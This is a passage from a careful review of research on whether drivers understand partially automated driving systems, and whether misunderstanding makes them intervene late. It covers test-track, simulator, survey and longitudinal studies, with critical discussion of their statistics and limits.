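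Thill and colleagues interpreted the result at the T-junction as an effect of "system awareness", meaning the driver's understanding of how the system works. A simpler explanation is that "Avoid queue" gives the driver useful news about the road, and most people would take another route after hearing it from a passenger or the radio. Drivers could also see the traffic jam, which some gave as a reason for trusting the system. The experiment shows that people are more likely to take advice when given a reason, but not that they took it because they understood the system better or thought it more intelligent.

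Drivers with basic navigation also changed gear earlier with justified eco-driving advice than with basic advice. The stars may have contributed, since only the justified version awarded them. Coasting increased by about the same amount with either version. One participant saw no point in the car explaining that he should change up because the engine speed was high. Drivers may gain most from reasons they could not have worked out themselves.

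The extra information had mixed effects on drivers' reported awareness. About 90% of those with basic navigation and no eco-driving advice said they were fully aware of the traffic around them, compared with 55% of those with two justified systems. But only 55% of the first group said they had seen animals at the roadside as a safety hazard, compared with around 80% of the second. Drivers who feel less aware may therefore be no worse at noticing hazards, and a survey that asks drivers how aware they are could be misleading.

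### Two systems in one car

Surprisingly, drivers with justified navigation and basic eco-driving advice used more fuel than any other group except the one with basic navigation and no eco-driving advice.

| Estimated fuel use (litres per 100 km) | No eco-driving advice | Basic eco-driving advice | Justified eco-driving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic navigation | 5.66 | 5.35 | 5.34 |
| Justified navigation | 5.41 | 5.54 | 5.27 |

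The fuel figures are weak evidence on their own, because the simulator estimated them and the averages are uncertain. For the surprising group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.25 to 5.82, which covers every average in the table. The gear changes give a clearer result. Drivers in this group changed up at an engine speed 115 to 323 rpm higher than drivers who had the same navigation but no eco-driving advice. Basic eco-driving advice went with worse gear changes when the navigation system gave reasons, but with better ones when it gave none.

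Thill and colleagues suggested that participants had treated the two systems as one and had mainly followed the advice that came with a reason. When asked how intelligent the vehicle was, participants seemed to judge both systems together. When asked how to improve the navigation, some wanted warnings of red lights and speed limit changes, which belonged to the eco-driving system.

The researchers called this evidence circumstantial, and there are reasons to doubt it. Because the question was about the vehicle's intelligence, participants may have answered about the whole vehicle. They could also tell the systems apart well enough to rate them differently. In the surprising group, about 75% said the navigation performed as they expected, but only 55% said so of the eco-driving system. This looks more like an unfavourable comparison between two systems than a failure to distinguish them.

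There was also no clear sign that these drivers ignored the eco-driving advice. They followed 97% of the gear recommendations within three seconds, compared with 94% among drivers with two basic systems. They also coasted more than drivers without eco-driving advice. Their late gear changes may have been ones they made without a prompt.

The result could also be a chance difference, as the group had 21 people. It had more young drivers and more people with experience of eco-driving systems than the other groups, although the researchers found no sign that this explained its behaviour. No corresponding effect appeared when the eco-driving advice came with reasons and the navigation advice did not. The researchers knew of no other study that had looked for this effect, and they wanted to see it replicated.

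If the effect is real, adding a function to a car could change what drivers expect of its existing functions, even if those work exactly as before. For example, a driver impressed by how well a car changes lanes might assume that it is just as good at detecting stopped vehicles. Counting the modes and their combinations would miss this kind of complexity, because it arises from the driver's impressions and not from how the functions work.

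The 2018 experiment did not find that sort of spillover, however. Drivers with justified navigation made worse gear changes, but if their good impression of the navigation had spread to the basic eco-driving system, they should have made better use of its advice. In a partially automated car, such an unfavourable comparison might help if it made drivers more wary of the weaker function. Both systems in the experiment only gave advice, so the results cannot show which effect would be stronger when the car is steering and braking. Researchers could find out by giving drivers the same lane centring with and without an impressive second function, and asking them where the lane centring would fail.

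## Experiments on wrong expectations and driver response

In the Skövde experiments, a driver who misjudged the car wasted some fuel or time at worst. In other experiments, a car controlling its own speed or steering approached something it would not avoid, and researchers measured whether the driver intervened in time. Most of these experiments test step (b) of the claim, that poor understanding changes how drivers behave. They provide much less evidence on step (a), because the researchers usually gave everyone the same system.

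### A car that drove almost perfectly

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues describe three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. Special software kept the XC90 in its lane and at a constant gap almost faultlessly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around either a balloon car or a full rubbish bag, which left the driver about three seconds before impact. Participants could also have seen the obstacle on a bend 14 seconds before they reached it, but the car in front then hid it again.

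The 30 people in the first experiment were told only that the car could drive itself for the whole trip and that they should supervise it. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person steered before the car braked. The car always stopped by itself, so it is unknown how many of the 30 would have crashed otherwise.

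For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their own responsibility. The other 60 had received half an hour of training, most of them in a classroom up to two weeks earlier. The training covered objects the car would not detect and included a video about having to brake for or steer around one. All 76 received reminders if they looked away for too long, and 30 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

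| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Rubbish bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |
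| All | | | 21 of 76 (28%) |

With so few drivers, the 95% confidence interval for that 28% runs from about 19% to 39%, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Reminding drivers to hold the wheel had no visible benefit, although groups of 30 are too small to rule out a moderate one. The reminders did improve attention. From 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment.

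Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had seen the obstacle but had mostly expected the car to deal with it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 among drivers who avoided the obstacle. Several explained that the car had driven without error up to that point, and one had not intervened "because I trusted the car". The researchers suggested that half an hour of good driving by the car may have outweighed what people had learned in training.

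*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) summarises an earlier simulator experiment in which Itoh noticed similar reasoning. Some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a vehicle that had already stopped. Itoh thought they might have expected this because they had repeatedly seen it brake behind vehicles that were slowing to a stop.

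Participants gave the trust ratings after the event, which makes the ratings weaker evidence. Someone who has just hit a rubbish bag may say they trusted the car because that is an easy way to explain the crash. Some crashes may also have had more to do with a lack of time to respond than with a firm belief that the car would act. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved, even though they were looking at the road when it first came into view. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

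Of the 21 drivers who crashed, only seven had held the wheel at any time in the last 15 seconds. Six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle, so inattention probably contributed to some of the crashes. But 15 drivers, a fifth of the 76, watched the road throughout those five seconds and still crashed.

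Victor and colleagues showed that the training did not prevent every crash, but they could not tell how many it prevented because they had no untrained group in a car that would fail to brake. In the two-page manual group, they also tested whether one failure would prepare people for another. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers let it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. Some drivers evidently did not learn a general lesson from the drift, which is roughly the assumption behind the more pessimistic of the earlier rare-failure calculations. It is unclear whether the others learned anything from it, because the experiment had no comparison group without the drift.

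### Drivers who knew the limits and drivers who did not

Victor and colleagues inferred drivers' expectations from what the drivers said afterwards, whereas Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, measured drivers' knowledge before observing how they responded. Gaspar and Carney's team did the study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in a simulator at the University of Iowa. The simulated car had adaptive cruise control but no steering assistance, so participants steered throughout.

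The researchers gave 231 volunteers a four-question quiz about adaptive cruise control. They recruited 39 people with three or four correct answers to a "strong" group and 39 with one or none to a "weak" group. They then widened the gap with different lessons. The strong group saw diagrams and descriptions of situations that the system handled badly, while the weak group learned little more than how to switch it on, set the speed and switch it off. In a longer test afterwards, the strong group scored 92% on questions about limits and the weak group 47%. Still, 36 of the 39 people in the weak group felt they now understood the system better.

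During a 40-minute drive, participants met three obstacles that the cruise control did not respond to: a slow motorcycle, roadworks, and a car that had drifted towards the hard shoulder. Among the drivers who switched the system off, which they could do by braking, those in the weak group came closer to the obstacle (p = 0.04). They also tended to switch it off later, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Five drivers in the weak group and two in the strong group hit the motorcycle, and one in the strong group hit the car.

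In another situation, the cruise control did detect a slow vehicle and began to brake. More drivers in the strong group than in the weak group switched it off, but those who did were no quicker than those in the weak group. If the strong group's drivers had simply been more alert, they would probably have been quicker here too, so the result suggests that knowing the limits was what helped.

However, the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. Eighteen drivers in the strong group had driven a car with adaptive cruise control before, compared with three in the weak group, so that experience may explain part of the difference. Drivers with higher test scores also switched the system off sooner when it ignored an obstacle (correlations of −0.31 to −0.36). These correlations add little to the group comparison, because the researchers had selected and taught the two groups so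 that their scores would be very different.

The experiment still supports step (b) fairly directly. Drivers who did not know the limits left themselves less room, even though all drivers faced the same failures by design. The experiment doesn't test step (a), since both groups used the same cruise control. It also doesn't suggest that poor knowledge usually leads to a crash, because most of the weak group avoided all three obstacles.

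### What a description does to later beliefs

Drivers who start with a wrong idea of a system may correct it through experience. In a 2013 experiment that Russell and colleagues summarise, Beggiato and Krems gave people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control before they used it in a simulator. A realistic description covered all possible failures, an idealised one left them out, and a wrong one added failures that never happened. According to *Effects of preliminary information about adaptive cruise control*, an abstract describing the same design, 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

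Participants began with different beliefs, which moved towards how the system really behaved. In a doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato reported that the more effort people needed to revise their mental model, the less they trusted and accepted the system. The idealised description raised trust at first, but trust fell steadily as drivers ran into limitations nobody had told them about. Beggiato concluded that trial and error without accompanying information was not enough.

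This experiment is relevant to how people learn a system's limits, which is part of step (a), but it did not compare simpler and more complex systems. The drivers' beliefs could converge because the failures occurred within three drives. Drivers who had read the wrong description had good reason to stop expecting failures that never occurred. The same reasoning would lead an owner to stop expecting a real failure that happens once a year.

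### Late responses without a wrong belief

Drivers can also respond late because their hands are off the wheel. In *Driving a Partially Automated Car with the Hands On or Off*, Cahour and colleagues (2021) compared hands-on and hands-off driving on simulated motorways and interviewed participants in depth immediately afterwards. Participants liked hands-off driving because it was comfortable and let them do other things. But in critical situations, they felt less safe and took over less well than when they were holding the wheel.

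PFA's *Conduite automatisée niveau 2 hands-off* (2021), a position paper from the French car industry, reports a similar comparison with 120 people in simulators at Renault and PSA. After about 20 minutes, the steering assistance cut out in a bend at 130 km/h, the system sounded an alarm and handed back control before an obstacle at 110 km/h, or the wheel briefly turned by itself at 50 km/h. Drivers with their hands off the wheel strayed further from their path and took longer to start avoiding the obstacle. Alerts for anyone who looked away for five seconds helped only slightly. PFA suspected that some drivers who looked back at the road were watching it passively and becoming drowsy. Cahour and colleagues may have used some of the same trials, so the two results may not be independent.

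These findings seem to contradict those of Victor and colleagues, who saw no benefit from holding the wheel. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, also found that holding the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded to a conflict, whereas drivers with high trust tended to respond late and to crash. The type of failure may explain the disagreement. If the steering cuts out in a bend, a driver who is already holding the wheel can correct the car's path at once. If the car is heading for a rubbish bag, the driver first has to decide that the car is not going to react, and holding the wheel doesn't help them decide.

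The French trials varied where drivers kept their hands but not what drivers knew, so the results suggest that a more convenient system could make takeovers worse without worsening drivers' mental models.

Drivers may also fail to notice that they have become slower to react to hazards. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a simulator study by George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia. Participants drove about six kilometres with or without automation. Those with automation rated their situation awareness higher, yet travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true of hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicators on, and of sudden ones, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign.

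The researchers took this mismatch as a sign that drivers form inaccurate mental models of the automation. But people can overestimate how well they are watching the road while knowing what the car can do. Nasser also said that drivers pay less attention once they no longer have to control the car, which could explain the slow reactions even if drivers had no false beliefs about the automation's limits. The study therefore supports step (b) only if misunderstanding caused the delay. It also compared automation with no automation, so it does not show whether a system with more functions would make the problem worse.

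Looking at a hazard late does not seem to be the whole explanation either. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, found that drivers with automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer in time to a collision than drivers in manual control. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed. The researchers also measured when drivers first looked at a pedestrian approaching from the left. Automation had a significant effect only in the version where the hazard did not materialise, and the researchers suspected that this result was due to chance. This fits the test-track finding that some people see a hazard and still wait. People who are used to being driven may reasonably give the car a moment to react, which is dangerous only if it does not react in time.

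### Changing the car as well as the description

Russell and colleagues came closer to testing step (a), because they varied the car's abilities separately from what drivers heard about them. Their experiment for the US road safety regulator used 96 drivers and a modified Infiniti Q50. In one version, the steering assistance kept the car centred and handled most curves. In the other, the car wandered between the lane lines and could not get round curves without help.

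The researchers told half the drivers that they might have to intervene "in rare circumstances", and the other half that they would probably have to intervene. They gave half of each group a car that did not match the description. Participants drove on public roads for about 45 minutes and then on a test track at 40 mph, where they sometimes had to text or watch a video. On the seventh of 12 runs, either a safety driver in the back secretly steered the car across the lane marking, or a car ahead unexpectedly braked hard and the vehicle between it and the participant's car swerved out of the way.

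On public roads, the optimistic description made drivers' odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time about three times as high, whichever version of the car they drove, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). On the test track, the description affected how much drivers looked away from the road only in the version of the car that steered well. In that version, drivers given the optimistic description spent 6.4 percentage points more of their time looking away than those given the cautious one.

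Neither the description nor the car's ability had a significant effect on how quickly the surprise was resolved. So the experiment supports the claim in step (b) that expectations change how closely people supervise, but not the claim that this makes their emergency response worse. However, the surprise with the braking car was a poor test of the second claim, because the adaptive cruise control could slow the driver's car by itself, so leaving it to do so was not a mistake. Several drivers who were watching the road told the researchers they had wanted to "see what the car would do".

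The surprise made people more careful, even though the researchers had told them no more surprises were planned. Their odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time fell by about half, and the share of time they spent looking away during the video task fell by eight percentage points. Their trust in the steering did not fall significantly, so drivers may supervise more closely without reporting less trust.

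The experiment did not separate complexity from reliability. The better steering assistance could do more and went wrong less often, but both versions had the same controls and display, so functional complexity stayed almost the same. The researchers measured trust and behaviour, but not whether drivers could predict where the steering would fail.

Victor and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 studies from fields such as aviation and process control. With more automation, people did better at routine tasks but were less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering when something went wrong. Like Endsley's conundrum, this finding is stronger evidence for the general worry about supervising automation than for the claim about added functions.

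To isolate the effect of complexity, researchers would need two systems that failed equally often, in the same situations and with the same warnings, but had different numbers of modes. They could randomly assign drivers to one of the systems, ask them where it would fail, and then stage one of those failures. If drivers of the more complex system made worse predictions, that would support step (a). If those drivers also responded later, and their wrong predictions accounted for the delay, that would support step (b).

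### Short drives and staged failures

Most participants in these experiments used the system for less than two hours, whereas an owner may use one for years. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) points out that many studies of cruise control had used people with no previous experience of it. Such people may know less about the system than owners. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control improved over four simulator sessions. AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) followed new owners for six months.

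More experience could also make drivers less watchful. In the study by Russell and colleagues, trust in the steering rose over a session of about four hours. An owner could therefore know more about the system's limits than a participant in an experiment but respond to them more slowly. Short experiments cannot show whether the added knowledge or the reduced watchfulness matters more.

Participants in these experiments also knew they were being tested. Victor and colleagues had two test leaders in the car, and some drivers who hit the rubbish bag remarked that the test was controlled and that hitting it was probably not dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in that group had decided not to intervene. They might have braked on a public road, so the 28% figure could be too high. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. On the other hand, most drivers in everyday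 traffic have nobody watching how well they supervise the car.

Drivers in a simulator are in no danger from a crash. Gaspar and colleagues used theirs without its motion system, and a car that hit something passed through it, so the number of collisions is a poor guide to what would happen on a road. The comparison between the strong and weak groups is more trustworthy because both drove in the same artificial conditions.

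None of these experiments can settle step (c), because the researchers decided how often the car would fail. Victor and colleagues measured how many drivers crashed when the car failed to avoid an obstacle that came into full view three seconds before impact. The harm on real roads also depends on how often the car fails, as in the earlier example of Cars A and B.

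## Surveys, knowledge tests and interviews

Unlike most of the experiments, surveys can include drivers who have owned their cars for years and can compare owners of systems that do more with owners of systems that do less, which is necessary to test step (a). But a questionnaire records only what drivers say about a system, not how they react when it fails.

### The British evidence review

The Department for Transport published its review in March 2026. NatCen, a social research organisation, searched academic databases and found 6,210 papers. The researchers used a large language model to help discard 1,003 irrelevant ones, screened the titles and abstracts of the rest, and picked 250 to read in full. Of those, 102 met their criteria, one of which was that the data were collected from 2017 onwards. They kept 59, favouring studies that took place on real roads, used sounder methods or covered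 topics of particular interest, such as hands-free driving.

Twenty-seven of the 59 studies in the review examined how well drivers understood what their systems could do. Ten of these were real-world studies, eight were surveys, eight used simulators and one analysed existing data. Overall, drivers had a limited understanding of where the systems stop working, and often expected too much of them in bad weather or complicated traffic. The review omits 43 eligible papers, so its counts do not cover all the research. The surveys relied on people who were easy to recruit, such as groups of Tesla or Volvo drivers, so their percentages may not hold for owners in general.

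The department wanted evidence to guide its rules for newer systems, including some that begin a manoeuvre without waiting for the driver to confirm it. Although drivers remain responsible in these cars too, the department advises policymakers not to rely too heavily on existing Level 2 research when judging the newer systems, and calls for separate studies. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the systems with the most functions, which the claim is mainly about.

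### Tested knowledge and confidence

Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed over 700 people in China, including owners and non-owners, about Tesla's Autopilot. According to the Department for Transport, only 9% knew that Autopilot, which relies on cameras, could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. About 20% wrongly thought that drivers could take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was active. Owners knew no more than non-owners, even though every question came from owner's manuals.

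If people had been guessing, more than 9% would probably have been right, so most seem to have believed that the car could detect pedestrians in the dark. That mistake is dangerous for anyone who uses Autopilot on unlit city streets, but it may make little difference to someone who uses it only on motorways and has had no reason to learn about this limit.

The respondents knew more about their own duties. Their average agreement that they had to monitor Autopilot was 3.87 on a five-point scale. Knowing their duties may matter more for safety than knowing each limit, if drivers act on that knowledge. People with a poorer understanding of Autopilot also said they were more likely to do other things while using it, such as reading or using a phone. This finding fits step (b), but it is based on what people said they would do, and the non-owners had to imagine using the system.

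DeGuzman and Donmez compared what drivers thought they knew with what they actually knew. In surveys published in 2021, they asked drivers in the United States and Canada about adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in general. Some drivers thought adaptive cruise control could respond to traffic lights, and owners again did no better than people who had never used the systems. In a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez, 369 Canadian users of Level 2 systems rated their own understanding highly but did badly on a test, especially on limitations. Drivers who thought they understood the system better trusted it more, but test scores were unrelated to trust.

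Drivers' confidence is therefore a poor measure of their knowledge, as the simulator study by Gaspar and colleagues also suggested. But this may not always be the case. In a Chinese survey by Huang and colleagues, drivers who considered themselves familiar with their systems generally knew more about them, although the researchers were cautious about comparing the two measures directly.

Zhang and Steinbach, in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation*, report that American drivers also came to prefer and trust Level 2 technology more between 2019 and 2025. The systems improved over those years, so a survey of attitudes cannot show whether drivers' trust matches the systems' abilities any better than before.

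### Older and newer functions

The Chinese survey comes closer than most to testing step (a), because it asked the same drivers about both simpler and more advanced functions. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, analysed answers from 287 owners, about half of whom drove Teslas. All had cars with functions beyond cruise control and lane centring, such as automatic lane changes or traffic light recognition.

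The owners rated 49 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The researchers gave each answer a score of 100 × (5 − |R − P|) / 5, where R is the owner's rating and P is the perfect rating, which is 6 for a true statement and 1 for a false one. For example, rating a true statement 4 earns 60 points.

| Subject of the statements | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| What adaptive cruise control does | 68.4 |
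| What lane centring does | 56.2 |
| What the more advanced functions do | 56.0 |
| Limitations of the whole system | 62.2 |

Huang and colleagues expected drivers to know the traditional functions better than the newer, advanced ones. Drivers did score higher on cruise control, but they scored no better on lane centring, which is also a traditional function, than on the advanced functions. Because each driver answered all the questions, the 12-point gap between cruise control and the advanced functions cannot be due to different people buying different cars. It could still be due to familiarity, since cruise control has been on sale for longer.

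These scores give little information about limits, the subject of step (a). The researchers grouped all the limitations together because several functions share them. Bad weather, for instance, can affect both cruise control and lane centring. The survey therefore cannot show whether drivers find the limits of automatic lane changing harder to understand than those of cruise control.

Picking ratings at random would give an average score of 50 on this scale, so 56 is a very poor result. But 34 of the 49 statements were true, so someone who strongly agreed with everything would score about 69, well above the actual average of 60.4. If the cruise control statements were more often true than the others, drivers who tended to agree with everything would seem to know cruise control best.

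Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers’ Mental Model*, reanalysed the same 287 responses to separate knowledge from this tendency. They applied signal detection theory, which uses the share of true statements a person accepts (H) and the share of false ones (F). Knowledge is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. In an invented example, one driver accepts 84% of true statements and 50% of false ones, and another accepts 50% and 16%. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling true statements from false ones, but the first is much more inclined to accept any statement about the car.

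The researchers adapted the method to ratings and found that trust was more closely associated with bias than with knowledge. This may help explain why DeGuzman and Donmez found no link between trust and test scores. A driver's trust may depend more on a general readiness to believe things about the car than on what they know about it.

### Who is in control after the driver steps in

Mode confusion is a different gap in understanding. A driver can know what each function does but not which ones are still running. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues surveyed 838 licensed drivers, mostly American and British, between December 2022 and February 2023 for *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (2024). They described partial and conditional automation without naming a product and asked who would be in control after the driver braked, steered or accelerated. Only 229 respondents had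 used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

| What the driver does | Say the driver then steers, Level 2 | Say the driver then steers, Level 3 | Say the driver then controls speed, Level 2 | Say the driver then controls speed, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 77% | 52% | 87% | 83% |
| Turns the wheel | 94% | 85% | 46% | 43% |
| Accelerates | 44% | 41% | 86% | 82% |

Kim and colleagues compared the Level 2 answers with the owner's manuals of cars from nine makers. In all of these cars, cruise control keeps running after the driver turns the wheel, so nearly half the respondents were wrong about whether the car would still control its speed. A driver who steers around a parked van, believing that cruise control has switched off, could be surprised when the car accelerates. Respondents rarely chose "I don't know", so many probably didn't realize they were guessing.

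The right answer to some questions depended on the car. Turning the wheel switched off the steering assistance in five of the nine cars but not in the other four. Drivers who learn how one car behaves may therefore be wrong about the next, even if neither car is complicated.

Respondents expected a Level 3 car to keep doing more of the driving after an intervention than a Level 2 car would. They also disagreed more about who would steer a Level 3 car after the driver braked. People may find the more capable system harder to predict, but the researchers had no Level 3 cars to check the answers against, and few respondents are likely to have driven one. Over 99% said they would keep their hands on the wheel after intervening in a Level 2 car. For Level 3, the figure was between 60% and 77%, rising to 95% when the car had asked the driver to take over.

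Some people do not know whether they use these functions. In *I don’t know if I use it*, Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) reanalysed the same 838 responses and found that about 6% of people were unsure whether they used adaptive cruise control, compared with 3.7% for lane keeping. People who drove less than 5,000 km a year were overrepresented among those who were unsure. Adaptive cruise control is no more complicated than lane keeping, so lack of practice or confusion with ordinary cruise control may explain the uncertainty better than complexity does.

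Car owners can also be wrong about which functions their car has. In the summer of 2025, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Do I have it?*) surveyed 1,487 American owners of models that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping. The share who did not know may be higher, because anyone who guessed "yes" was right. Owners who wrongly said no have a very poor mental model, but they are unlikely to rely too much on a function they think they do not have, so poor understanding can lead to disuse as well as overreliance.

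### Owners of three systems

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) compared users of three systems to find out whether people understand some less well than others. The IIHS study surveyed 604 regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and the first version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist between January and November 2021. Only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving.

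| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Think texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| Have had to step in suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 48% | 23% |
| Aged 55 or over | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| Have owned the car for more than 25 months | 48% | 59% | 30% |
| Answered by phone and not online | 90% | 33% | 50% |

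The first row fits the claim fairly well, since ProPILOT Assist was arguably the most basic of the three systems and its owners were by far the least comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. But people can feel comfortable doing something they know to be wrong. Most of those who said they were comfortable were thinking of free-flowing motorway traffic, where the systems work best.

Hands-free design probably accounts for some of the difference. If a car lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, they may think they don't need to watch the road either, although Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether owners thought this. Hands-free design cannot be the whole explanation, because Autopilot required hands on the wheel and 42% of its users were still comfortable not watching the road. Tesla's marketing and the name "Autopilot" may have encouraged them, as experiments on product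 names suggest.

The three cars also attracted different buyers. Autopilot users were the youngest and Super Cruise users the oldest, yet both groups were much more comfortable than ProPILOT Assist users, so age alone does not explain the pattern. Income, interest in technology and attitudes to risk might help explain it. Length of ownership might matter too. ProPILOT Assist users were the least likely to have owned their cars for more than 25 months, so their trust may have had less time to grow. But Super Cruise users were the most comfortable, even though they had the largest share of owners in their first year (33%). The survey methods also differed, and people often admit less to an interviewer than in an online survey, so the figure for Super Cruise might be too low.

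Experience of failures does not explain the pattern either. Autopilot users were not the most cautious, even though about twice as many of them had needed to step in suddenly because of unexpected behaviour. Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users reported such events about equally often but differed greatly in how comfortable they were. The groups also ranked differently depending on the question. Autopilot users were the most likely to watch videos on a phone or other device while the system was driving: 20% did so at least sometimes, compared with 9% of ProPILOT Assist users and 5% of Super Cruise users.

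Mueller and colleagues concluded that their data could not separate the effects of the driver from those of the design. The survey shows that attitudes differ greatly between systems, but not that having more functions causes the difference.

### Assumptions about shared steering

A later IIHS survey, *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025), asked what happens when a driver using lane centring steers towards one side of the lane, for example to give a lorry more room. Because the question was about a specific behaviour, the answers could be checked against what each system did. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept helping to steer. Autopilot and Super Cruise switched their lane centring off, and Super Cruise resumed only once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and the system could detect the lines.

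The researchers showed a video of this manoeuvre to 1,260 owners between August 2023 and March 2024 and asked how their own cars would respond. Most owners in each of the four groups thought the lane centring would stay on, which was right for Ford and Nissan but wrong for Tesla and General Motors. The owners may all have been making the same natural assumption, so a correct answer does not prove that a driver has learned anything about the car.

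This is better evidence for step (a) than the comfort ratings are. Autopilot and Super Cruise had an extra change of mode, and most of their owners did not know about it. An owner who wrongly believes the lane centring is still on could let go of the wheel after passing the lorry, when the car is no longer steering itself. But the result also suggests that the number of modes matters less than whether they match what people expect. Ford and Nissan owners did not need to know how their systems worked, because the cars did what most people would assume.

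The answers seem to conflict with those in the Delft survey, in which 94% thought the driver would be steering after turning the wheel. The wording probably explains this, since small changes in a question can make drivers look well informed or badly confused. Kim and colleagues asked who would mainly be steering after the driver had overridden the car, whereas IIHS showed a gentle movement within the lane.

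Owners also misunderstood whether their systems allowed hands-free driving. Many people whose systems required hands on the wheel thought they could let go for long periods, while some owners of hands-free systems thought they could not. The second mistake makes driving less convenient but is unlikely to cause a crash.

The true level of confusion may be higher than the survey suggests. To take part, people who said they used one of the systems had to look at a picture of a display from their car's maker and find three pieces of information, such as whether the system was helping to steer. Mueller and colleagues reported in the preprint that 1,491 people failed, as many as passed. Some may have been pretending to own the car, but any real owners among them were probably more confused than those who passed.

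### Correct answers and unsafe use

A driver may pass a knowledge test and still misuse the system. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and an early test version of Full Self-Driving. They found that a correct mental model of the system's capabilities and limitations did not guarantee proper use. The driver quoted in the title admitted using Autopilot "too liberally".

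Tesla had emailed users of the test version to warn them that it might do the wrong thing at the worst time, and told them to keep their hands on the wheel and not become complacent. Drivers who ignore such a warning may still believe it. They may be bored, or may have looked at a phone many times before without consequence. In those cases, overreliance does not come from the misunderstanding described in step (b), and more information about the system's limits might not change it.

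The interviews cannot show how common this is, because Nordhoff and Hagenzieker recruited people through groups on sites such as Reddit and Facebook, and then through those people's contacts. Drivers who discuss Autopilot in their free time probably know more about it than the average owner, so poor knowledge could play a larger part in other drivers' misuse.

A driver can also answer a question wrong and still drive safely. Someone who believes that adaptive cruise control never brakes for stationary cars would be wrong if it sometimes does, but would be careful to brake early. Most knowledge tests count this mistake the same as believing that the car always brakes, even though that belief could lead to a fatal crash.

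## Studies of drivers learning on real roads

In surveys from China and North America, owners of driver assistance systems knew no more about them than people who had never used one. This suggests that drivers learn little from use, but the surveys compared different people at one point in time. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether use improves drivers' knowledge.

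### Six months with a new car

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* (2022), Carney, Gaspar and colleagues gave the same test six times over 24 weeks to 37 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The test had 20 true-or-false statements, each with a confidence rating, and three traffic scenarios to explain. Each week, the owners also reported how far they had driven with the cruise control on and whether the car had done anything they did not understand. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety co-funded the study.

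| Average score | Week 1 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Questions about its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| All questions | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Confidence in the answers | 70.6% | 84.1% |

The owners knew what the system did almost from the start. Their knowledge of its limits rose by about eight points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Their confidence rose more, and that increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). By the end, 12 of the 37 owners averaged 67% on the test but 90% for confidence.

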